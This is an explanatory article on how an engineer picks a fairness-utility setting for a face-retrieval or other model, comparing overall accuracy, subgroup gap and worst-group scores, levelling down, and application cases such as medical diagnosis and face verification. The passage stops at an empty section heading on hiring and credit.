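# Choosing a fairness-utility setting for a model: overall accuracy, subgroup gap and worst-group performance

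## What is being chosen, and the scores used to choose it

Machine learning models often serve some groups of people better than others. Researchers have developed many training methods to narrow the difference, but these methods usually reduce accuracy. How much they reduce accuracy and improve fairness depends on hyperparameters, which are values fixed before training starts. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses the term "trade-off hyperparameter" for a value that controls how much performance is traded for fairness. A common example is the weight on an extra training term that penalises differences between groups. A setting is one combination of hyperparameter values, together with the model trained with them.

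Suppose an engineer is building a system that takes a photograph of a face and searches a stored collection for other photographs of the same person. The engineer trains it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of face photographs in which some groups are rare. *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (Dullerud, Roth and colleagues, 2022) counts 85.7% of its LFW training images as White, 8.4% as Asian, 4.2% as Black and 1.7% as Indian. The engineer tries a fairness method with thirty combinations of hyperparameter values, producing thirty models. Another model comes from plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which aims at average accuracy and has no fairness term. The engineer lists the models in a table, with one row for each model and its scores in the columns, and must choose one to put into service.

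The engineer cannot avoid the choice by keeping all the models. Each setting needs its own training run, which produces a different network that places the same photographs at different positions. Search compares positions, so the query and the stored photographs have to pass through the same network. The engineer could run two complete systems side by side, but would then have to choose a rule for sending each query to one or the other. Keeping the code's default values is also a choice, and probably one that somebody made for a different dataset. The setting that goes into service is called the operating point, after a plot on which every setting is a point, with utility (how well the model does its task) on one axis and fairness on the other.

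### Embeddings, labels and data splits

The positions are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent items. Training places similar items close together. A network $\phi$ maps an image $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in a $D$-dimensional space, and the distance between $\phi(x_i)$ and $\phi(x_j)$ represents how different the two images are. Dullerud and colleagues use 128 dimensions for their bird images. Training such embeddings with a deep network is called deep metric learning.

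To retrieve images, the system embeds the query image, computes its distance to every image in the stored collection (the gallery), and returns the nearest ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) lists image search, face verification and the re-identification of people across cameras as typical uses. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which picks from a fixed list of classes, an embedding can also handle classes absent from the training data. A face-matching system needs this whenever a new person enrols.

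Each image has two labels, a class and a sensitive attribute. The class is what retrieval should match, such as the person's identity in a face collection or the species in a collection of bird photographs. The sensitive attribute, such as skin tone or sex, is what an evaluator uses to divide people or items into groups. A match counts as correct only if the class agrees, so when the sensitive attribute is sex, photographs of two different women share its value but are not a correct match. The methods in the engineer's table belong to fair representation learning, which is meant to make embeddings carry less information about the sensitive attribute or serve the groups more equally.

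Group labels can be rough, and their errors affect every group score. Dullerud and colleagues took the race labels for LFW from numerical scores that earlier researchers had published, counting any score above zero as membership. They warn that confidence in some of these labels is quite low.

The engineer uses training data to fit the network's weights, validation data to compare settings, and test data to estimate how well the chosen setting performs on images not used in either step. If the engineer instead picks the setting with the best test score, that score will probably overestimate performance on new images, because the best of thirty noisy results is likely to be partly due to luck. Musgrave and colleagues found roughly this problem in most metric learning papers, which used no validation set and reported the best test accuracy from checks made at intervals during training.

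It is better to take the validation data from the training portion. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) describes one way to do this. Half the data is reserved for testing and the other half is split into four parts. Four models are then trained, each on three parts, with the remaining part used for validation. For their face datasets, Dullerud and colleagues set aside 20% of the training set. A fifth of a group that makes up 1.7% of the images is about 0.3% of all the images, so the validation score for a rare group can be based on very few photographs.

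### Measuring retrieval, for everyone and for one group

Recall@k is the share of queries for which at least one of the $k$ nearest neighbours belongs to the query's class. With $k=1$, only the nearest image counts. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026), which searches an eye-clinic database for the patient a retinal image came from, reports Recall@1 as the proportion of queries for which the right patient ranks first.

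To compute Recall@k for one group, Dullerud and colleagues restrict the queries to that group and leave the gallery whole. Write $X$ for the collection, $X_a$ for the images with value $a$ of the sensitive attribute, $Y(x)$ for the class of $x$, and $NN_k(x)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ in all of $X$, leaving out $x$ itself. Then

$$\text{Recall@}k\,(a) = \frac{1}{|X_a|} \sum_{x \in X_a} \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } \tilde{x} \in NN_k(x) \text{ has } Y(\tilde{x}) = Y(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

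Replacing $X_a$ by $X$ gives the figure for everyone. Neighbours are drawn from the whole gallery. If they came only from the query's own group, a small group would have an easier search because it would have fewer wrong candidates, and errors that mistake a person for someone in another group would not be counted.

Recall@1 can score a model too high or too low. Musgrave and colleagues describe a query with ten correct images to find, where a model that ranks one of them first and nine wrong images after it still gets a perfect score. If a person has only one photograph in the collection, the query fails whatever the model does, because there is no correct neighbour to find. LFW has many such people, so Dullerud and colleagues do not consider Recall@1 a good measure on it. They used normalised mutual information to choose their training hyperparameters on LFW.

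Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes. An algorithm, usually k-means, sorts the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, without access to the class labels. The evaluator then compares the two groupings. The Stanford NLP Group, in an online textbook chapter on clustering, illustrates the idea with search results for "jaguar", which a good clustering would separate into the car, the animal and the operating system. With $C$ for the cluster assignments and $Y$ for the true classes,

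$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(Y; C)}{H(Y) + H(C)}.$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class of a randomly drawn image, and the mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is how much knowing the image's cluster reduces that uncertainty. NMI ranges from 0, when the clusters give no information about the classes, to 1, when they match the classes exactly. Renumbering the clusters does not change NMI, as *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (2017) notes. To score one group, Dullerud and colleagues cluster the entire collection and then apply the formula to that group's images alone.

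NMI tends to be higher when there are more classes. Musgrave and colleagues computed it for untrained networks with random weights. One scored 23.6 out of 100 on a bird dataset with about 200 classes and 81.2 on a product dataset with about 20,000. NMI scores can still be compared between settings tested on the same images, but comparing two groups is riskier if one has many more classes, or far fewer images per class, than the other.

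The uniformity measure $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ ignores class labels and looks at the shape of the cloud of embeddings. It comes from Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, who call it spectral decay. A singular value decomposition of the embeddings gives one number per direction, large where the embeddings vary a lot and small where they hardly vary. Dividing these numbers by their sum gives shares $s_1, \dots, s_D$, and $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, of these shares from perfectly equal ones:

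$$U_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \log \frac{1/D}{s_i}.$$

Lower values are better. With two directions and equal shares, the value is 0; with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. Roth and colleagues leave out the largest singular value because it can obscure the others. On three image datasets, they found a clear inverse correlation (stronger than −0.63) between this measure and Recall@1 on classes absent from training, which is why a low value is considered a good sign. It is only indirect evidence, though, because embeddings scattered at random would also spread evenly in all directions but retrieve nothing useful. Dullerud and colleagues compute $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for a group from that group's embeddings only.

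All of these measures describe how well a model handles images from a given group. Some research on image search instead defines fairness by who appears in the results. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes neutral text queries such as "a person in a suit" and compares each group's share of the top 100 images with its share of the dataset. A system could do well on that comparison and still match one group's faces badly.

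### Overall score, subgroup gap, worst-group score

Each measure gives one number per group, so the engineer must summarize these numbers to rank whole models. Three summaries are common. They work the same way for classifiers, with accuracy or a similar rate in place of Recall@1.

The overall score is performance averaged over all test cases, so large groups count most. One plainly trained model in the study by Dullerud and colleagues had these Recall@1 values on LFW (low in absolute terms, partly because of the people with a single photograph):

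| Group | Share of test images | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 87.3% | 0.390 |
| Black | 4.6% | 0.331 |
| Indian | 1.8% | 0.325 |
| Asian | 6.3% | 0.310 |

Weighting each value by the group's share gives 0.381, the overall figure that the study reports. A plain average of the four groups would be 0.339. The overall $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$, however, is not an average of the group values. For a model that the same researchers trained with a fairness method, it was 0.129, below all four group values (0.137 to 0.456), which is impossible for an average. An overall $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$ therefore describes the pooled embeddings and can look better than the value for every group.

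The subgroup gap is the difference in performance between better-served and worse-served groups, and smaller is fairer. With two groups there is little to argue about. With more, evaluators have to decide which groups to compare and how to combine them, and the four values above give quite different gaps depending on the answer:

| Version of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best group minus worst group | 0.390 − 0.310 | 0.080 |
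| Majority group minus mean of the others | 0.390 − 0.322 | 0.068 |
| Largest distance from the group average | 0.390 − 0.339 | 0.051 |
| Better-served half minus worse-served half | 0.3605 − 0.3175 | 0.043 |
| Mean of the other groups minus worst group | 0.349 − 0.310 | 0.039 |
| Mean distance from the group average | (0.051 + 0.029 + 0.014 + 0.008) / 4 | 0.026 |

For one model and one measure, the largest figure is about three times the smallest. Dullerud and colleagues calculate the gap differently for different datasets. For birds, which are grouped into twelve colours, they subtract the mean of the six worst-served colours from the mean of the six best-served. For skin tone, they compare the three lightest categories with the three darkest. Han and colleagues, who catalogue the options, note that a plain mean over groups weights every group equally, while squaring the distances first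 gives larger distances more weight.

Some evaluators use ratios instead of differences, and ratios are ambiguous in the same way. The worst value in the example is 91% of the group average but 79% of the best group's value. If a rule required at least 80%, a threshold Han and colleagues mention from work on disparate impact, the model would pass when compared with the average and fail when compared with the best group.

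The sign of the gap also depends on how it is computed. Best minus worst is never negative, but majority minus minority is negative when the minority does better. With $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where lower is better, majority minus minority is negative when the majority does better. A gap of −0.05 is no fairer than one of 0.05, so an engineer who picks the model with the smallest value may accidentally choose an unfair one. Sorting by absolute value avoids this.

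The worst-group score is the model's performance for the group on which it performs worst. Larger is better, except for $U_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the worst group is the one with the highest value. In the example the score is 0.310, for the Asian group, which is not the smallest group in the data. The evaluator identifies the worst group separately for each setting, so two rows of the engineer's table can show scores for different groups.

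*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports worst-group performance next to a global score. The worst-group score is the true positive rate of the worst-served group, which is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. For one uncorrected model on LFW, it was 0.232. The global score in the same evaluation is AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random same-person pair as more similar than a random pair of different people, and it is close to the maximum of 1.0. Part of this contrast comes from the measures, since AUROC covers every possible threshold and the true positive rate uses a single strict one. The engineer would need the same measure for the worst-served group and the whole dataset to see how much of the contrast comes from differences between groups.

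## Why the three scores rank the same settings differently

If the engineer ranks the thirty models by overall score, by subgroup gap and by worst-group score, each ranking can have a different model at the top. Noise causes some of these differences, but the rankings could differ even if the engineer knew every score exactly, because each score combines the same group results in a different way.

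### An invented example with four settings

Suppose there are two groups and four models. Group M makes up 90% of the test cases and group N the other 10%. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Score for M | Score for N | Overall score | Gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.898 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.888 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.854 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
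| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.739 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Setting 1 has the highest overall score, setting 3 the highest worst-group score and setting 4 the smallest gap. Ranking the settings by gap exactly reverses their ranking by overall score. Many people would probably choose setting 2, although it doesn't rank first on any of the three measures, because compared with setting 1 it lowers group M's score by 0.02 and raises group N's by 0.08.

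Setting 4 has the smallest gap, even though settings 2 and 3 both score higher for both groups. On a plot of overall score against gap, all four settings lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other setting dominates them. An engineer who looks only at overall score and gap therefore cannot see that settings 2 and 3 are better than setting 4 for both groups, but a plot of M's score against N's shows this.

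The overall score also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. If M and N each made up half of it, the overall scores would be 0.810, 0.840, 0.830 and 0.735, and setting 2 would come first without any change to the models. Setting 1 comes first when M makes up more than 80% of the cases, setting 2 when M's share is between a third and 80%, and setting 3 when it is below a third. The subgroup gap and worst-group performance do not depend on the mix, although a group's score is noisier when the group is rarer.

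### One formula for all three scores

Write $M$ and $N$ for the two groups' scores and $p$ for M's share of the cases, and suppose that M is the better-served group. The overall score is $O = pM + (1-p)N$ and the gap is $G = M - N$. Replacing $M$ by $N + G$ gives $O = N + pG$, and so

$$\text{worst-group score} = O - p\,G.$$

For setting 2, this is 0.888 − 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.78, as in the table. The worst-group score is thus the overall score minus a penalty for the gap, and the group sizes fix the size of the penalty. All three criteria have the form

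$$O - \mu\,G,$$

where $\mu$ is the amount of overall score that the engineer would give up to make the gap one unit smaller. With $\mu = 0$ this is the overall score, and with $\mu = p$ it is the worst-group score. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the ranking becomes a ranking by gap, with the overall score only breaking ties. In the example, the best setting changes with $\mu$ as follows:

| Value of μ | Setting with the highest O − μG |
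|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.57 | 2 |
| 0.57 to 2.30 | 3 |
| Above 2.30 | 4 |

The worst-group score corresponds to $\mu = 0.9$, where setting 3 is best, and an average that counts both groups equally corresponds to $\mu = 0.4$, where setting 2 is best. So setting 2 is best for a wide range of moderate preferences, and an engineer who compares only the three standard scores will miss this.

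### How a large penalty rewards levelling down

Written in terms of the two groups' scores, the formula is

$$O - \mu\,G = (p - \mu)\,M + (1 - p + \mu)\,N.$$

At $\mu = 0$, each group is weighted by its size. Raising $\mu$ shifts weight from M to N, and M's weight reaches zero at $\mu = p$. Above $p$, M's weight is negative, so lowering M's score raises the total. The criterion then rewards levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

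If a change to training lowers M's score in setting 3 from 0.86 to 0.81 and leaves N's at 0.80, the overall score falls from 0.854 to 0.809 and the gap from 0.06 to 0.01. With $\mu = 3$, the total rises from 0.674 to 0.779, although neither group's score improves.

With $\mu$ below $p$ this cannot happen, because both weights are positive and a setting that dominates another on the group scores also has the higher total. At $\mu = p$ there can be ties. Settings with scores of (0.86, 0.80) and (0.82, 0.80) have the same worst-group score, and an engineer who broke the tie by gap would choose the one where M scores lower. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) describes a better tie-break called leximin, which takes the settings with the best worst-group score and chooses the one that is best for the second-worst group, and so on upwards.

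Training with a fairness penalty can produce settings like number 4. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained simple classifiers on three samples of an employment dataset, adding a fairness penalty to the training objective and varying its weight. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the Pareto frontier for men's and women's losses, so other models could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. Plain training avoids this problem in theory, because it minimises a sum in which every group has a positive weight. The paper proposes searching only along the frontier and choosing the fairest model there. In the invented example, this rules out setting 4 and selects setting 3, which has the smallest gap of those left.

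Levelling down also happens outside training experiments. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta's system for evening out who sees certain ads raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### Groups that change places, and more than two groups

The identity holds only if M is the better-served group in every setting. Suppose the engineer trains a fifth model that scores 0.82 for M and 0.86 for N. Its worst-group score, 0.82, is the best so far. Its overall score is 0.824 and its gap is 0.04, so $O - 0.9G$ is 0.788, which is below setting 3's 0.80. The formula no longer gives the worst-group score because the penalty must equal the better-served group's share, and that group is now N, with 10%. The penalty above which levelling down raises the combined score also drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

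A version with equal weights avoids the difficulty:

$$\min(M, N) = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + N) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|M - N|.$$

This holds whichever group is ahead. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, use the same form for error rates, with a weight on each group's error and a third on the gap. They note that equal weights give the worst-group criterion.

With more than two groups, the overall score exceeds the worst-group score by the groups' average lead over the worst-served group, weighted by each group's share. For the plainly trained face model described earlier, that is 0.381 − 0.310 = 0.071. The gap between its best and worst groups is 0.080, so a $\mu$ of about 0.89 would turn the overall score into the worst-group score. Another model would need a different $\mu$ because its middle groups would have different scores, so no single value works for the whole table.

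The subgroup gap and worst-group performance can also disagree after dominated settings are removed. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, say that on the Pareto frontier the two criteria are identical for two groups but can differ for three or more. Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 for three groups, and another scores 0.80, 0.78 and 0.58. The second has a smaller gap between best and worst (0.22 against 0.30) but a lower worst-group score (0.58 against 0.60). Neither dominates the other, because the second is better for the middle group and worse for the other two.

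Even with two groups, the subgroup gap and worst-group score can favor different settings on a short list if the worse-off group changes between settings. Suppose one setting gives the two groups scores of 0.90 and 0.78, and another gives them 0.77 and 0.88. Neither dominates, but the second has a smaller gap (0.11 against 0.12) and the first has a higher worst-group score (0.78 against 0.77). A continuous frontier would include a setting between these two where both groups score the same, and it would beat them on both gap and worst-group score.

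### Generalised means

Another way to give the worse-served group more weight is to change the kind of average. The generalised mean, or power mean, of group scores $s_g$ with weights $w_g$ that add up to 1 is

$$W_q = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, s_g^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$, this is the ordinary weighted average. Lowering $q$ makes low scores count for more. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) gives two limits. As $q$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare. As $q$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, which is the worst-group score.

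In the four-setting example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, setting 1 comes first for exponents $q$ = 1, 0 and −1. Setting 2 comes first from about −3 to −26, and setting 3 comes first below that. Group N is so small that only an extreme exponent gives the same choice as worst-group performance. Setting 4 never comes first. A generalised mean rises whenever any group's score rises, so levelling down cannot raise it. In this respect it is safer than subtracting a multiple of the gap.

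A generalised mean with $q$ below 1 penalises inequality, because it equals the ordinary average multiplied by one minus the Atkinson index, an inequality index that economists use. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) connects these means with the Atkinson index and other inequality indices.

Power means of scores and of error rates can rank the same settings differently. For error rates, the engineer minimises the mean and uses exponents above 1, so that large errors count for more. The same work shows that, apart from the ordinary average and the worst-group extreme, no fair average of scores is equivalent to a fair average of errors. In the example, an exponent of 2 on the error rates puts setting 2 ahead of setting 1 (0.118 against 0.121), while with scores it takes an exponent close to −3. Reporting only "a power mean" leaves out whether it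 was taken over scores or error rates, which can change the choice.

### The ethical views behind the scores

Liang and colleagues name their criteria after views about how to distribute benefits. A utilitarian designer minimises total error, which gives a small group little weight. A Rawlsian designer, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error of the worse-served group. An egalitarian designer minimises the difference between the groups and uses total error to break ties. However, work on generalised means uses "egalitarian" for the minimum, which Liang and colleagues would call Rawlsian. Kong (2025) writes in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that most research on fair machine learning implicitly appeals to the ideal of distributing goods equally.

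The scores match the theories only loosely. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that these theories mostly concern individuals, while fairness metrics compare groups. The subgroup gap can be zero even when there are large inequalities inside each group. Rawls is a partial exception, because he illustrates his principle with the prospects of social classes. But he was concerned with the least advantaged people in society. The worst-group score measures performance for the group that a particular model serves worst, which could easily be made up of different people.

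Hertweck and colleagues also separate theories by what it takes to check them. One model's scores are enough to check whether the groups are equal, but checking whether the worst-served group is doing as well as possible requires comparing the model with the feasible alternatives. So a published gap of 0.01 can look like a success to a reader who never sees the scores of the rejected settings.

A point of score may also not mean the same thing for both groups. In the example, the best score that any setting achieves is 0.92 for M and 0.80 for N. Setting 3 is 0.06 below the best for M and equal to the best for N, while setting 2 is 0.02 below the best for each group. An engineer who minimises the largest shortfall, or regret, chooses setting 2.

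Minimising the largest regret can also favour the group with the most room for improvement, as Han, Banerjee and Sun show with workers in North Dakota. They predict income from age and compare each prediction rule with a baseline that predicts the average for everyone. The possible improvement over this baseline is about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers, so non-white workers nearly always have the largest regret. Minimising it gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than under the baseline, at −74%. They prefer to maximise the smallest percentage, which gives both groups 57%. The worst-group score has a related weakness. If one group's photographs are blurrier, that group may stay the worst in every setting, and then only its score affects the choice, even when its remaining possible gains are tiny.

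### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have argued for decades about levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off to reduce inequality. If equality is good in itself, levelling down seems to improve something even when nobody benefits, which critics of egalitarianism find absurd. In an extreme case from Hertweck and colleagues, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, they all die, whereas unequal shares could save eight of them.

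ECPR, a European association of political scientists, lists three egalitarian answers to the levelling-down objection. Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect, but consider this a modest claim that is easy to accept. Others hold that equality is valuable only under certain conditions, chosen to exclude levelling down. Still others count the fairness of a distribution as part of each person's good, so levelling down does benefit someone. There are also egalitarians who object to unequal treatment because it wrongs people, without claiming that equal outcomes are better. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly on either side of this division between valuing equal outcomes and objecting to unequal treatment, and that one must first say in which ways an inequality is bad.

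*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a minimum level for each group, and argues that this makes levelling down impossible. With a minimum of 0.85 for M and 0.70 for N, setting 4 drops out and setting 3 has the smallest remaining gap. But the protection depends on where the minimum is set, because M's score could still fall to 0.85 with no benefit to N.

Brown (2003) notes in *Giving Up Levelling Down* that egalitarians can find some value in levelling down while denying that it is ever an improvement all things considered. An engineer can express this "better in one respect" answer in the formula by keeping $\mu$ above zero, so that the gap counts as bad, but no higher than $p$, so that harming M alone never raises the total.

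This position has a drawback for the egalitarian. For any $\mu$ between 0 and $p$, the criterion is an average with extra weight on N, so someone who cared only about giving the worse-served group priority, and not about equality, could use exactly the same rankings. If the same group is worse served at every setting, the two views differ only when $\mu$ is above $p$, where levelling down improves the score. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, makes the related point that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves people who value both equality and well-being room to give equality only minimal weight.

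### When a worse result for both groups can be on the frontier

The formula shows that a large penalty can favour setting 4, but not whether there was a better way to shrink the gap. Liang and colleagues answer this for two groups. In their model, a designer chooses an algorithm, or a random mixture of algorithms, and each choice produces an error rate for each group. One result beats another if it is at least as good on M's error, N's error and the gap, and better on at least one of them. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no other result beats. It always includes the ordinary Pareto frontier of the two error rates, and sometimes includes other results too.

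Which case applies depends on the inputs, the information the algorithm uses. The inputs are group-balanced if M has a lower error than N under the algorithm that is best for M, and N has a lower error than M under the algorithm that is best for N. The frontier then contains nothing beyond the Pareto frontier, so raising both groups' errors is never justified, however much weight fairness gets. The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both algorithms. The frontier then also includes a stretch where both errors rise and the gap shrinks. The version that Liang and colleagues published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026 states the result as an "if and only if".

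*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that with balanced inputs, the Pareto frontier includes a point where groups M and N have equal errors. M has the lower error at the frontier point that is best for M, and N has the lower error at the point that is best for N, so the errors are equal somewhere in between. That point has no gap, and it beats any result in which both groups have higher errors. With skewed inputs, one group has the lower error along the whole frontier, so full equality, if it is possible, lies off the frontier.

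Inputs are skewed when the same prediction rule is right for both groups but the outcome is harder to predict for one of them. This could happen if medical records are more accurate for rich patients than for poor ones. If the groups need different rules but their outcomes are equally easy to predict, the inputs are balanced.

Liang and colleagues tested two medical datasets. The first covers 48,784 patients and is used to predict who will have many chronic illnesses. The algorithm best for Black patients had error rates of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for White patients, while the one best for White patients had rates of 4.9% and 1.8%. White patients had the lower error rate both times, so the inputs are skewed, and a designer who cares enough about the gap could defend raising both error rates. The second dataset has 101,766 records of diabetes patients and is used to predict who will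 return to hospital. Men and women both had error rates of about 39% under either group's best algorithm, so this is a balanced case with almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

The four invented settings look skewed, because M does better than N both in setting 1 (the best for M) and in setting 3 (the best for N). Setting 4 is therefore on the fairness-accuracy frontier, judging by these four settings alone. This means only that someone who dislikes the gap enough could prefer setting 4 without being inconsistent. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should, but they cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of payments over one that was at least as good for everyone and better for at least one person.

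They also derive a threshold that matches the one in the formula, for a regulator who controls which information an algorithm receives and can treat the groups' data differently. If the regulator puts more weight on the gap than on the advantaged group's accuracy, the best policy under their assumptions is to add noise to the advantaged group's data.

The theory allows random mixtures of models, but a table of thirty trained models does not contain any. Suppose three models score (0.90, 0.78), (0.78, 0.90) and (0.76, 0.76) on two groups. The third is worse for both groups than either of the others, but its gap of zero is the smallest in the table. Sending each query to one of the first two models at random, with equal probability, would give both groups an expected score of 0.84. It makes sense to look for something between the two better models before accepting a setting that is worse for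 both groups.

### When the scores agree

If there are two groups and the same one scores higher at every setting, a setting with both the highest overall accuracy and the smallest gap also has the highest worst-group accuracy. This is because worst-group accuracy equals $O - pG$, where $O$ is overall accuracy, $G$ is the gap and $p$ is the higher-scoring group's share of the examples. This can fail when the higher-scoring group changes between settings.

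Sometimes the same setting has the best overall and worst-group scores but not the smallest gap. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and fully flexible models, this can happen when either a person's group adds nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known, or the inputs nearly reveal the group. In both cases a single model gives every group the lowest error it can have. If one group is harder to predict, a gap remains, and the only way to close it is to raise the error for the groups that are easier to predict. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they used linear models on the chronic-illness data. The lowest-error points for Black and White patients were very similar, and the main remaining choice was whether to raise both error rates for a smaller gap.

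In other cases the gap and worst-group scores agree with each other but not with the overall score. In the invented example, setting 3 does best on both after the engineer deletes setting 4. Martinez and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a model on the Pareto frontier that serves all groups equally also has the best possible worst-group result.

All three scores agree when the groups are alike in the data. If group membership is statistically independent of both the inputs and the outcomes, every algorithm has the same error rate for both groups, so a change that reduces errors for one group also reduces them for the other. The diabetes records nearly meet this condition, so a designer choosing a model for them would lose very little by using the wrong score.

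## Deciding which score matters for the application

The engineer should write down the criterion for choosing a model before looking at any results. After seeing the table of thirty models, the engineer could defend almost any of them. In the invented example, each of the four settings comes first on some criterion. An engineer who picks the score last may settle on one because it favors a model they already like.

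One objection to setting the criterion in advance is that people often don't know how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap until they see what the available models achieve. A required worst-group score of 0.80 doesn't help them choose if no model scores above 0.75. The engineer can reasonably revise the criterion after seeing validation scores, as long as they record what changed and why, and don't use the test data to revise it.

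Facts about the application usually narrow the choice of score. One is who a mistake harms, because a false alarm and a missed case rarely harm the same person equally. Another is whether one group's results can improve only if another's get worse. Sometimes a law or standard also prescribes a measure, which the engineer must report whatever else guides the choice.

### Diagnosis from medical images

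Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) argue in *MEDFAIR* that different clinical tasks need different criteria. For diagnosis, they favour the worst-group score. Reading one patient's scan correctly takes nothing away from another patient, so narrowing the subgroup gap by lowering performance for the better-served groups helps nobody and conflicts with the medical principles of doing good and doing no harm.

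Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure in a small group. More than 90% of the people in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, have European ancestry. If a model trained on it became 10 points less accurate for everyone else, its overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. An engineer who chooses by the subgroup gap may reject a model that finds more disease in every group but has a wider gap.

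The worst-group score can also mislead if one group's labels are less accurate. Zong and colleagues cite evidence that label errors in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, are much more common in some groups than in others. When a label is wrong, the evaluation counts a correct reading as a mistake. The group with the most label errors may then look like the worst-served group, and the engineer would choose the setting that best reproduces those errors. Having doctors relabel a sample of that group's images would show how large the problem is.

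Zong and colleagues measure performance by AUC (also called AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. But a clinic acts at one threshold, so the share of ill patients the model misses in each group at that threshold is a closer measure of the actual harm.

One recommendation for scarce resources, such as intensive care beds, is to look at the subgroup gap, because giving a bed to one patient denies it to another. But the worst-group score works at least as well there. Suppose groups M and N each have ten patients in urgent need and the hospital has ten beds. One model gives eight beds to patients from M and two to patients from N, and another gives five to each group. Their overall scores are equal because both serve ten urgent patients, but the second model has a smaller gap and a higher worst-group score. The two measures must agree here because the worst-group score is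 $O - pG$, where $O$ is the overall score, $G$ is the gap and $p$ is the better-served group's share of the patients. $O$ is the same for both models, and $p$ is one half because the groups are the same size.

The gap and the worst-group score can disagree only if a model wastes beds. A third model might give four beds to urgent patients from each group and two beds to people who could have waited. Its gap is zero, like the second model's, but its worst-group score is lower (four in ten rather than five in ten) because two fewer urgent patients get a bed.

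### Face verification

A verification system compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their embeddings are closer than a threshold. A false match occurs when the system accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match locks the owner out. If police use the system to look for a suspect, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

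Recall@1 measures neither error, because it only compares distances from the same query. Suppose one setting halves all the distances between group N's photographs while keeping them far from everyone else's. Every query from N keeps its nearest neighbour, so N's Recall@1 doesn't change. But photographs of two different people from N that were 1.0 apart are now 0.5 apart. If the system accepts pairs closer than 0.6, it will match them and let each person unlock the other's phone.

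The engineer therefore needs both error rates for every group at the single threshold the system will use. Tuning a separate threshold for each group before the comparison would hide how much the groups' error rates differ at that shared threshold.

False match rates are so small that groups are better compared by ratio than by difference. Suppose that four groups have rates of 1, 1, 2 and 8 in 10,000. The largest difference, 0.0007, looks negligible, yet the system mistakes people in the last group for someone else eight times as often as people in the first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, has used the highest group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. In this example, the geometric mean is 2 in 10,000, so the ratio is 4. Dividing by the lowest rate would give 8, but that figure is less stable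 because the lowest rate may depend on one or two errors. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, covers how to measure and report such differences between demographic groups.

A ratio also improves when the lowest error rates rise, so it shouldn't be the only criterion. For a phone, a sensible approach is to require every group's false match rate to stay below a fixed limit, then choose the setting with the lowest false non-match rate for the worst-served group. The limit protects owners from strangers, and the second step guards against meeting that limit by locking out owners in one group.

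### Hiring and credit

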